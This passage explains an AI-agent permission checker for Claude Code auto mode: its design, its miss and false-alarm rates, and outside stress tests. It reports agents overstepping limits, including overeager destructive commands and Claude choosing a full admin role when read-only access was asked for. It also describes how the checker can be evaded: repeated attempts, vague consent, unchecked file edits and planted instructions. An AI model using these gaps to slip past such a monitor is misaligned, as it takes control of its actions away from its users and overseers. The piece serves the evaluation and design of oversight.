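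The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, because these could lead it to a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved something earlier. The agent's confidence therefore has no direct influence on the verdict. The checker doesn't read the results of commands either, since a web page or file might contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic tried including both explanations and results, the checker became worse at catching overeager actions. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it read only the agent's commands, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

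If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the checker can't see enough to tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, much as a reviewer told to look for bugs is harder to satisfy. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. Anthropic first published these error rates:

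| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the first had caught. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker correctly identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Claude Opus 4.7 also inferred permission too readily in the security test.

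When the system blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and tells it to look for a safer way without working around the block. The system turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and if no user is present it ends the run. This keeps interruptions rare, but it gives an agent that is sure of its plan more than one try. If each of three attempts at a dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of getting past the checker, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a checker that blocks an action once is likely to block it again.

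### Later changes and outside tests

By August 2026, Anthropic had given the checker more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. It had also added "hard denies", which the user's instructions cannot override. The user can still permit other dangerous actions by naming the exact action, but a general request such as "clean up the repo" isn't enough. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the checker with invented cases, and Anthropic then strengthened it. The checker's miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

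In one example from Anthropic's own use, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The checker detected that the role went far beyond the request.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* reports the worst outside result. It stress-tested the checker on tasks where the user's goal is clear but the limits of the permission are not. The test covered 253 actions that changed something, and according to OwnYourAI's summary, 81% of the unsafe actions got through. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* adds that 93 of the 253 actions were file edits, which never reached the checker. The tasks were ambiguous by design, so 81% is not a reliable estimate for everyday use, nor is 17% for the hardest cases. The unchecked file edits are still a real gap, because an agent can often use an edit to do what it would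 otherwise do through a command, and version control only helps if somebody looks at the change in time.

Willison agrees that the checker works better than constant approval prompts, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's comparison with human testers, and wants more independent evidence about planted instructions. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* supports that caution by describing an attack that worked in three or four of five runs. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. This protects against bad actions whatever their cause, including overconfidence, but it also rules out tasks that need that access, such as merging columns in a customer database. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

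An approval rule is the easiest protection to justify for the address merge, because the company already knows that deleting a column from a live database is dangerous and needs no past results to write the rule. A separate checker can cover commands the rule doesn't list. A threshold based on past results would suit work the agent repeats hundreds of times, rather than a one-off merge.

| Design | What it relies on | What it costs | How it fails |
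|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal threshold | Labelled past cases from the same source, and a human who answers correctly | Many questions if the model's probabilities are poor | New work differs from the past cases, or errors concentrate where the agent didn't ask |
| Trajectory calibration | Token probabilities and a few hundred runs with known results | Collecting and labelling the runs | New tasks are much harder, or the estimate comes after the damage |
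| Optimal stopping | A calibrated running estimate and a reliable helper | Labelled runs, and some wasted work before each handover | Failing runs look like successful ones, or the helper can't rescue the task |
| Approval by consequence | A good list of dangerous actions and an attentive human | Interruptions even when the agent is right | The action isn't on the list, or the human approves it without reading |
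| Separate checker | A second model's judgement of what the user authorised | Extra computing and a few blocked harmless actions | A vague request passes for consent, or the action takes an unchecked route |
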